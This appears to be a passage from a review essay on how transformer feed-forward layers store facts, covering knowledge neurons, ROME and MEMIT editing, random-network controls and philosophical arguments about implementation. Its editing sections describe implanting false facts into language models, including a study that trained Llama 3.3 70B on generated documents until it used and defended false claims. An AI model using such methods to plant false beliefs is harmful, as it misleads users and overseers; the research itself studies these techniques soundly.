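In the Gemma layer, 66% of the features learned by the transcoder had an output direction unlike that of any hidden unit, and only 3.2% closely matched one. The transcoder may have split mixed units into simpler parts, or it may have produced features that the layer does not use.

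Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence for the second explanation, although they also found some useful splitting. They studied 13 transcoders and used a looser definition of a match that covered both input and output weights. Only a minority of features matched a single hidden unit, but these accounted for about half or more of feature activations in the later layers. When they trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting weights, most of the features that appeared both times matched a single hidden unit. This is another reason to treat hidden units as real parts of the layer.

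Studies that switch units off provide similar evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 hidden units are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found small groups of units that account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of prompts.

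Shabalin and Piotrowski also used 1,500 two-word phrases to test whether hidden units act as entries for single items. For each phrase, they found the learned feature and the hidden unit that best detected it, then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases with learned features, but for almost none with hidden units. A classifier could still detect the phrases from the hidden units with high accuracy, so the units carried the information even though almost no phrase had its own unit.

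If the layer were a table of phrases with one hidden unit per phrase, the result would have been the opposite. The number of hidden units may partly explain the result. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more hidden units, the share rose to 20.1%.

### What a random network does to the scores

Patterns in the results might come from the input text rather than from training, because the text is just as orderly when the network is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on several versions of Pythia, a family of open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

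One version was the trained model, and another was the same model before training. In two more, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, either everywhere or everywhere except in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The final version kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A language model then wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each description, the model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the version with random token vectors scored close to chance. In the smallest model, random weights scored lower than trained ones.

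The random networks could score so well because random layers preserve enough of a token's embedding for an autoencoder to find a feature that responds to that token. One feature in layer 12 of an untrained model responded to "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe, even though the model had learned none of these meanings.

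Heap and colleagues could better distinguish the trained model from the random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased with depth, and some features in later layers responded to many different words with a common meaning. In the random models, features remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The researchers claim that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something real in trained models, without ruling out that they do.

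Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on real language models but kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a description test, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

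*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such controls should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis falsely identified regions that responded to the people's emotions. The paper lists similar false findings for many ways of interpreting neural networks. It warns especially about effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

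Geva and colleagues did not run their tests on a randomly initialised model, so we can only infer how this control would have affected their results. It would probably weaken the findings for the lower layers most. A key that responds to any prefix ending in "substitutes" closely resembles the untrained feature for "trainers", and a random network might well have many such keys. The finding that every sampled key had a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the lower layers had learned to store anything.

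The topics in the upper layers are harder to explain this way, because the features of random networks did not become more abstract with depth. The matches between keys and values in those layers are also better evidence of learning. With random weights, a unit's value has no connection to its key, so a unit that responds to "owing in large" and favours "part" is unlikely to arise without training.

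## Tests by editing and deleting

Deleting or overwriting entries tests more directly whether facts have their own entries. If they do, deleting an entry should remove one fact and little else, as deleting a unit from the parity table makes only one string come out wrong. Overwriting an entry should replace the fact wherever the model uses it. Researchers have tried both on language models, by switching off hidden units and by rewriting the second matrix of a layer.

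### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the hidden units that express particular facts. They studied BERT-base, a transformer that fills in blanks. It has 12 feed-forward layers, each with 3,072 hidden units. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored hidden units by their effect on the probability of the right answer, "Dublin".

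Their scoring method, integrated gradients, raises a unit's activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and adds up how strongly the probability responds along the way. If ā is the normal activation and P(a) is the probability of "Dublin" when the unit has activation a, the score is

ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα = P(ā) − P(0)

The right-hand side follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As written, the score is the drop in probability from switching off that unit alone.

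Dai and colleagues tested each fact with about nine differently worded prompts and kept the units that scored highly on most of them. They adjusted the cut-off for each relation, such as "capital of", until the average number of units per fact was between two and five. The average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact therefore depends at least as much on the cut-off as on the model.

Setting these units to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% of its value on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to units chosen for their high activations changed the probability by less than 2%. The size of these effects is more informative than their direction, which is expected because the method selects units whose removal makes the right answer less likely. A fall of 29% would reduce a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, whereas deleting a fact's only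 entry from a table would leave no answer at all.

The small overlap between facts is better evidence for separate entries. Two facts about different relations shared only 0.09 units on average. The units also responded more strongly to web texts that mention both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, than to texts that mention only the first. But two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 units on average, so some units seem to belong to a relation such as "place of birth" rather than to a single fact.

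Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by altering the values of these units. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they altered random units. The method did worse when Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL with false facts to which the model had assigned low probability. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model.

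### The same search on grammar and in another model

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied this search to a rule of grammar. They looked for the units that make BERT choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one, and found one unit for singular and one for plural. The search found the plural unit for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Switching it off also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, although these words were not used in the search.

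The method that picks out "knowledge neurons" also picks out this unit, even though it affects the grammar of many nouns and so is not an entry for a single item. The unit doesn't follow the grammatical rule exactly. Switching it off lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often precedes a plural. The changes in probability were rarely large enough to matter, and reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

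*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied integrated gradients to the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small and listed the top 20 units for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight units each appeared in 16 to 19 of the 20 lists. If the top units stored the facts, the lists for "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au" (the symbol for gold) should differ.

Setting the top 20 units to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Balogh found that these units push predictions towards common words such as "the" and "and". Removing them stops them from suppressing an answer that attention has already brought into the residual stream. On this account, the last layer adjusts predictions rather than retrieving facts.

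This result does not directly refute Dai and colleagues. By their formula, switching off a unit with a high positive score makes the right answer less likely. Balogh's lists therefore presumably include units with large negative scores, or else the units behave differently when 20 of them are switched off at once. Dai and colleagues also kept only about four units per fact, and they studied BERT, which reads text in both directions. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's units store facts.

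The study is also narrow in scope. Balogh, its sole author, examined one layer of a model with 124 million parameters and found no comparable structure in the other 11 layers. Earlier work had found that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote correct facts about a subject. Balogh explains the difference by the depth of the layers. In his account, the middle layers still need to promote the right answer, but by the last layer it is usually a strong candidate already, and the remaining task is to correct the prediction when it is wrong. If feed-forward layers do store facts, the middle layers are therefore a better place to look for them than the last layer.

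### Rewriting a fact with one formula

Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model's answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the answer depends on information in that vector.

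Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

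They tested this by changing facts with rank-one model editing, or ROME. It uses the output-matrix reading, which treats the second matrix alone as the memory. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs two vectors:

- The key k is the list of activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over texts with different random beginnings.
- The new value v* is an output for the layer that makes the rest of the model answer "Paris". Gradient descent finds this vector while the weights stay fixed.

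Write W for the second matrix, so that the layer's output for the key is Wk. Let C be the sum of the outer products of activations over a sample of Wikipedia text, much like the C in the chosen-example reading. The edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

To check it, multiply both sides by k. Because C is symmetric, (C⁻¹k)ᵀk equals kᵀC⁻¹k, which cancels the denominator:

W′k = Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*

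The edited layer returns exactly the new value for the key. For any other list of activations q, its output changes by

(v* − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The edit therefore spreads to other inputs in proportion to how well they match the key.

The formula needs only an invertible C and a nonzero key, so it works equally well on a layer with random weights, even if W never stored a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

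The formula also works on a layer that calculates. The two-bit parity counter has the output weights (1, −2), and its activations for the input 11 are (2, 1), which give 0. Suppose we want it to return 1 for this input. With C computed from the four possible inputs, C⁻¹k is (0, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 1, so the new weights are

(1, −2) + (1 − 0) × (0, 1) = (1, −1)

The layer now returns 2 − 1 = 1 for 11, and its answers for 00, 01 and 10 are unchanged. This is a perfect edit by the usual standards, but the counter had no separate entry for 11, and the edit has turned a layer that computes parity into one that computes "or".

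Suppose we take C from all 1,024 inputs to the ten-bit layers and use the formula to change the answer for one string with five ones from 1 to 0. In the table, only that string's answer changes. In the counter, the edit changes the answers for all 252 strings with five ones, because those strings produce identical activations, and leaves the other 772 answers the same. The edit succeeds in both layers, but we can tell them apart by which other answers it changes.

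Editing a language model also requires finding a v* that makes the later layers produce the new answer, which algebra does not guarantee. This is not a demanding test, since in GPT-2 XL the search can adjust 1,600 numbers to change a single answer. *ALOE* (2026), which proposes a different editor, separates writing a new value from choosing which inputs should receive it. ROME's formula solves the first problem by construction, so evidence about how the model holds its facts has to come from the second.

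### Paraphrases, reversals and negations

Meng and colleagues used CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts, to test how far edits spread. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases on the edited prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the true answer, the true answer had the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, slightly below the 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

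The model's free text also changed. After an edit made medicine the field of the physicist Pierre Curie, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine and worked with the physician Joseph Lister. The new value evidently contained more than the word "medicine". Two of the other editing methods also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor, but this one did not.

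The paraphrase score, however, is a weaker test of the layer than it seems. A GPT model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so at the last token of "Space Needle" the feed-forward layer receives the same input whether the sentence continues "is in" or "is located in the city of". Because the key comes from this token, the formula makes the layer return the same new value for both wordings. Only a change in the text before or within the subject's name can alter the match. The score is still informative, because only testing can show whether the later layers turn that value into "Paris" for both wordings.

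Prompts that omit or reword the edited subject are a harder test. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, but the model still continued "Rome is" with "the capital of Italy". After they changed the recommended professional for a toothache from "dentist" to "lawyer", the model recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but a dentist for "tooth pain". On larger sets of reversed relations and synonyms, ROME edits scored much lower than the 96–100% they achieved on the edited facts, in both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B.

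These failures count against the idea that the edit changes the model's knowledge of Canada, but not against lookup. A printed list of countries and their capitals has the same limitation, since changing the entry for Canada does not change a separate list sorted by capital. Meng and colleagues had pointed out that edits work in one direction and that changing both directions takes two edits. The failures do show that the model does not answer both questions from a single entry.

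Negation is a test in which the subject's name stays the same but the answer should change. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made 2,000 edits to each of two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with nine editing methods. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then asked the edited models to complete both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and the same sentence ending in "is not". These are the shares of prompts on which Llama gave the new answer after editing with MEMIT, a successor of ROME that spreads each edit over several layers:

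| Test set | "is" | "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

In the first three sets, the model usually gave the new answer even when the sentence denied it. One would expect this if the edit mainly ties the subject's name to the answer, because "not" comes too late to affect the key. Some of the errors may reflect a general weakness of language models with negation. The last row, however, shows that later words can still block the new answer.

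Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new fact was true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen gave the new answer to 93.4% of plain prompts but classified only 37.3% of the new statements as true. Both kinds of question use the same subject name, so the later layers apparently use the new value when the model completes a sentence but often not when it classifies one as true or false.

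### Whether edited facts have consequences

Editing one fact should also change a model's answers to questions that depend on it. If a model is edited to say that someone studied at Harvard instead of Trinity College, it should place their student years in Boston, not Dublin. An earlier evaluation, cited by Niu and colleagues, found that editing methods scored about 50% on such questions, compared with about 90% on paraphrases.

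Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested less direct consequences in Llama 3.3 70B. They tried to implant 24 false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Then they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in bakeries or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models edited with AlphaEdit, a newer method in the same family as ROME, mostly failed to use the claims in such tasks.

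Training the model on 40,000 generated documents written as if a claim were true often worked. The model used the claim in its answers and defended it when another model argued against it, though it was less consistent about blatant falsehoods such as a new law of gravity. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because Slocum and colleagues had to split detailed stories into the single-sentence edits it accepts. It also doesn't show how the successfully trained models stored the claims. Varied documents were important to the training's success, so the training may have taught the models many related associations as well as the claim itself.

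A ROME edit adds a term to the old matrix, so the matrix's original contents are still part of the sum. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that a single sparse mask, which blocks a small part of the model's workings, reversed more than 70% of edits that weren't used to find the mask. The feed-forward layers still encoded the original facts, and the researchers conclude that such edits suppress the retrieval of stored knowledge rather than modify it.

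The usual tests miss some side effects of editing. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) describes a model that scored the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before and after 1,000 edits. But the edited model was much worse at judging when to trust a document that contradicted what it had learned, even about facts that nobody had edited. A random change of matched size did far less damage. People who develop editing methods now acknowledge the broader problem. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) lists "superficial editing" and the lack of a systematic understanding of where factual knowledge resides among the field's open challenges.

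### Editing away from where the fact seems to be

Meng and colleagues gave another argument for storage in the middle layers. On average over many facts, ROME generalised best when it edited the layers that causal tracing had identified. If tracing finds where a fact is stored and editing replaces what is stored there, then editing each individual fact should also work best in the layers where tracing locates it.

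In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing results predict editing success, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact and edited it at nine layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, edits succeeded slightly less well where the tracing effect was stronger (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

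ROME's average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted little when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, used other editing methods, or tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which copies the set-up of causal tracing. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

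Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit to another layer can override the stored information because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. On this view, tracing shows where information about a fact appears in a normal run, while editing shows where one can change the answer. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role feed-forward layers play at the end of a subject's name.

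Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a starker case outside feed-forward layers. An earlier method had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as the place where the model represents truthfulness. With that method's own intervention, editing these heads made answers more truthful than editing random heads did. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best intervention at each location, 16 random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones, and as well as retraining the output weights of all the heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were each sufficient on their own. Although truthfulness differs from a fact about the Space Needle, if an edit works in many places, its success in one of them is likewise little evidence that the model stores anything there.

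### The case for stored facts

Researchers can think that feed-forward layers store facts without claiming that every successful edit locates a stored entry. Garcia and colleagues cite studies of hidden units and editing as "strong empirical evidence" that these layers are a place where models store facts. They add that trained models have repeatedly been found to store arbitrary facts at about the best rate theory allows. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes the storage as "distributed but partially localizable".

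Meng and colleagues' tracing results support this more modest view, and so does the fact that their edits spread to paraphrases but not to most similar subjects. When they edited attention in the late layers instead, the model merely repeated the new answer. Original facts survived in feed-forward layers after editing, which also suggests that these layers contribute to recall.

But a layer can contribute facts without storing each one in a separate entry. Kohonen's matrix spread each item over many shared weights and would still count as a memory. The more specific claim that a few hidden units hold each fact has much weaker support, since switching off the units that Dai and colleagues found left most of the right answer's probability intact.

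Edits behave differently in a model with separate entries. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tested a model with a built-in memory whose rows the network can address. Changing only the most active row replaced the fact in every case, and the change carried over almost completely to questions that needed the fact as one of two steps (0.989 on average, where 1 is perfect). The edit could also affect other facts in the same part of the memory, more often when their internal vectors were similar. Changing all 320 rows worked no better for the intended fact and disturbed far more of the others.

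## When a description that fits everything can still explain

Some claims about feed-forward layers follow from the algebra, so they hold for every layer, even one with random weights. Others describe particular trained layers and could turn out to be false. The two kinds are easy to confuse:

| True of every layer | Able to fail |
|---|---|
| The output is a sum of values weighted by coefficients. | A few hidden units supply most of what matters for a given answer. |
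| Every hidden unit has a key. | The key responds to a pattern that people can recognise. |
| Every key has a value. | The value favours words that tend to follow that pattern. |
| Deleting a hidden unit removes its term from the sum. | Deleting a hidden unit removes one fact and little else. |
| One can rewrite the second matrix to return a new output for a given set of activations. | The rewriting changes one fact wherever the model uses it, and no other facts. |

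The left column is notation, so only the claims in the right column need experiments. Those experiments also need controls. The description tests on random transformers showed that a claim can pass a test it could have failed and still be weak evidence of what a model learned.

A description that fits every layer may still be useful. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about such descriptions for decades, and their arguments help identify what the key-value form can and can't explain.

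### A rock that runs every program

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have thought that having a mind means running the right computation. Hilary Putnam, who had helped develop this view, attacked it in *Representation and Reality* (1988) by arguing that every ordinary physical object runs every computation of a simple kind. Chalmers sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

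A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock lies in a garden from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity keep disturbing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we label its condition in each successive minute s₁ to s₇, we can define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". By this definition, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. Other definitions would match it to other automata. In the philosopher Oron Shagrir's summary, John Searle made a similar claim in 1992, that the wall behind him runs the word processor WordStar.

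Chalmers objects that Putnam's definition covers only what happened in those seven minutes. He says a real implementation must still go from A to B if it reaches A another way or if conditions are slightly different. It must also have states for the parts of the program that this run never reached.

This requirement is easy to meet. Chalmers shows that an object implements every automaton that takes no input if it contains a clock, which steps reliably through a sequence, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. If the automaton takes input, the object must also give the right outputs and keep a record of everything it has received. Even then, a machine that always outputs zero would count as one that tests whether a number is prime and outputs zero regardless of the result.

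Chalmers therefore also requires that each component of a computer's state, which usually has many, correspond to a separate region of the object, and that the regions interact as the components do for every combination of their states. An object could still meet this condition if every region recorded the states of all the others. But an object with three components would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers thinks that even these objects shouldn't count as implementations, but leaves open what further condition would exclude them. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) replied with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of a program.

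The hidden-unit reading meets Chalmers's conditions. Each entry has its own weights, and one can change any activation without changing the others. The formula gives the right output for every input and after every such change. The entries can be defined before the layer runs, rather than afterward to fit what it did.

The chosen-example reading is closer to Putnam's construction, because one can pick the entries freely. Unlike the definition for the rock, it gives the right output for every possible input. But its entries are not separate parts of the layer. For the two-bit parity counter with the chosen inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the matches are a₁ − 2a₂ and a₂, so raising only the second match by 1 requires raising a₂ by 1 and a₁ by 2. With a third example, one can't set all three matches separately, because they depend on the same two activations.

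### Rival theories of the same behaviour

Psychologists faced a related problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about mental images. Some thought that people who imagine a letter use an internal representation much like a picture. Others thought that people use abstract statements, or propositions, about the letter's shape. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone can't settle the question, because experiments can test a representation only together with the processes that use it.

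In Anderson's scheme, a theory has three processes. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus into an internal representation, transformation (T) changes that representation, and decoding (D) produces a response. Suppose a rival type of representation preserves all the distinctions in the original. Then some function f translates each original representation into its counterpart, and f⁻¹ translates it back. If we write the operations so that they apply from right to left, the rival theory can use

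E* = f E, T* = f T f⁻¹, D* = D f⁻¹

Running the three in turn gives

D* T* E* = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E = D T E

since each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it. The two theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus. They can also predict the same reaction times if their corresponding steps take equally long.

Anderson applied this to experiments in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture theory, people rotate a grid of filled and empty squares in small steps until the letter is upright, then compare it with one in memory. In the propositional theory, they represent the letter as a list of its lines and angles, with a number for its tilt that changes slightly at each step. Both theories predict that people take longer to judge letters that are tilted further.

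The rival theory that the proof guarantees may be implausible, because it has to translate back and forth at every step without taking any longer. Anderson accepted that simplicity, efficiency or evidence from the brain might favour one theory over another. He also pointed out that experiments can still refute a theory along with its equivalents. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions, because differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively.

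Lawrence Barsalou made a similar argument about concepts in 1990. People might recognise a dog by comparing it with individual dogs they remember, or with an abstraction such as an average dog. Barsalou argued that behaviour can't show which they use, because with suitable assumptions about processing, either theory can be made to predict the same behaviour.

For one measure of similarity, the two theories are exactly equivalent. If similarity is a dot product and ē is the average of n stored examples, then

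x · e₁ + x · e₂ + … + x · eₙ = n (x · ē)

For example, the query (2, 1) scores 5 against (1, 3) and 7 against (3, 1), for a total of 12. The average of the two examples is (2, 2), and twice its score of 6 is also 12. But if the memory squares each score before adding, the examples give 25 + 49 = 74 and the average gives 2 × 36 = 72. An experiment could then distinguish the theories if both specify how they measure similarity.

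A store of examples can also produce something that looks like an abstraction. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) describes a model that keeps a separate trace of every experience. A cue activates each trace according to how similar the two are, and the model returns the sum of the activated traces' contents, so it is a soft memory. When the cue is the name of a category, the model returns a typical member that it never stored. Jones (2018) describes similar models of word meaning, in which abstraction arises when the model retrieves stored episodes, not when it learns them.

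Evidence from inside the brain might help, as Anderson had allowed. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* (2022) reported signs of both averages and stored examples in the brain, but only stored examples in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Researchers who study neural networks have much better access, because they can read and change every activation. But they still must decide which activations correspond to which steps of an algorithm, and that decision can determine the result.

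### Aligning any algorithm with any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular way to test whether a network follows an algorithm. Researchers first specify which part of the network's activations corresponds to a variable in the algorithm. They then run the network on one input, replace that part with its value from a run on another input, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of outputs that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

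The part need not be a group of hidden units. A function called an alignment map can first recombine a layer's activations, as long as one can reverse it afterwards. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any limit on the map, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
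- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values actual inputs produce, directly or after earlier swaps, but not arbitrary changes to the activations.

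Each input produces distinct activations in every layer, so those activations contain enough information to compute any variable in any algorithm. An unrestricted map can compute the variable itself, then select activations that make the rest of the network produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting, because it needs perfect information about the network and its hidden states.

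The conditions do exclude some networks. Both of the earlier parity layers violate the second condition. In the ten-bit counter, all strings with the same number of ones produce identical activations, so no map could recover a string's first bit from the hidden units. In the table, every even string leaves all the units inactive.

To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to act as maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. The researchers tried to align the network with algorithms that compare the vectors within one or both pairs before answering. With linear maps, accuracy was much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones, which might suggest where the network makes the comparisons. With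 non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer suggested a location.

Non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. But for a third algorithm, which copies the first vector before computing the answer, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers attribute this to the maps being too small, because the first vector seemed to be identifiable from the network's activations.

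In another experiment, Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters read about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and had to name the one who received something from the other. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then selects one. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights.

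Random networks don't solve the task, so these results fall outside the theorem. They suggest that a sufficiently powerful map can supply an ability the network lacks. Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and during training their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that linear maps may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, that unrestricted maps succeed too easily to be informative, and that there is no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between.

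### Prediction as a test

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) relate this theorem to Putnam's argument. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map aligns the two, because the map lets a researcher control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they argue that not every such claim of implementation explains the network's behaviour well.

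They think a good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can say whether the pairs are alike in the same way, as in Sutter and colleagues' task. One explanation is that the child judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements. If that method is general, the child should also succeed when a pair of arrows replaces the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. Failure with the arrows would suggest that the method is not general.

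One of Sutter and colleagues' own results illustrates this test. Their non-linear maps worked on new sentences with names seen in training, but accuracy was low with names that weren't, so the maps had not captured a general method for finding the recipient.

Geiger and colleagues say the choice of permitted maps should depend on what we want to explain and how the system works. One reason to prefer linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear map can extract. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model that encodes one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, although small recurrent networks have done so. They also describe unrestricted maps as strikingly difficult to find. This fits the result for the algorithm that stayed at 50%, but not the experiments where reversible networks found nearly perfect maps.

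We can predict a layer's output exactly for any new input from its key-value form, but only by repeating the layer's whole calculation with the same weights. The description "this layer adds on a 97-hour clock" predicts the answers to 9,409 problems in one sentence. It is also false of nearly all layers, so we learn something when it is true of one.

### Two ways to fit everything

An unrestricted alignment map can make a network fit almost any algorithm, because the map can be whatever the fit requires. The key-value form, by contrast, fits so widely because it needs almost no mapping. It only groups the weights by hidden unit, so the resulting description is the layer itself with its terms in a different order. The form therefore isn't contrived in Putnam's way, and it correctly identifies parts that cause the output. Its weakness is that it fits every two-layer perceptron.

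Allowing only linear maps does not remove this weakness or rule out the chosen-example reading. If there are exactly as many examples as hidden units, multiplying by a matrix can convert the activations into matches and back again. Any 4,096 sufficiently varied texts would therefore work for a layer with 4,096 hidden units. Requiring a simple map guards against contrived descriptions, but a description can meet that requirement and still be true of every layer.

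These four descriptions differ in how much freedom they leave and in whether they could be wrong:

| Description | Does the layer fix the entries? | Can one vary each entry separately? | Is it false of some layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-unit reading | Yes, apart from their scale | Yes | No |
| Chosen-example reading | No | Only by changing several units together, and not if there are more examples than units | No, if the examples are varied enough |
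| Algorithm aligned by an unrestricted map | No | Only through the map | Only if a condition of the theorem fails |
| "Adds on a 97-hour clock using waves" | Yes, through the frequencies in its weights | Yes, by changing the units for one frequency | Yes |

Only the wave description helps explain why a network can answer sums that were not in its training data. The hidden-unit reading still helped in finding that description, because Gromov's formula specifies the wave in each unit's input and output weights.

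### What a universal notation is good for

Engineers can write any sound recording as a sum of sine waves, and the strengths of those waves help distinguish a flute from a violin. Audio compression also uses this form to discard detail that listeners are unlikely to notice. Keys and values are useful for similar reasons. Every layer has them, but we can learn about a particular layer by finding what its keys respond to and what its values promote.

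Whether the form itself explains anything depends partly on what counts as an explanation. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that we explain things by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. The key-value form does well by this standard, because closely related formulas cover attention, feed-forward layers and Kohonen's matrices. It also explains why ROME's edits work and how far they spread to other inputs.

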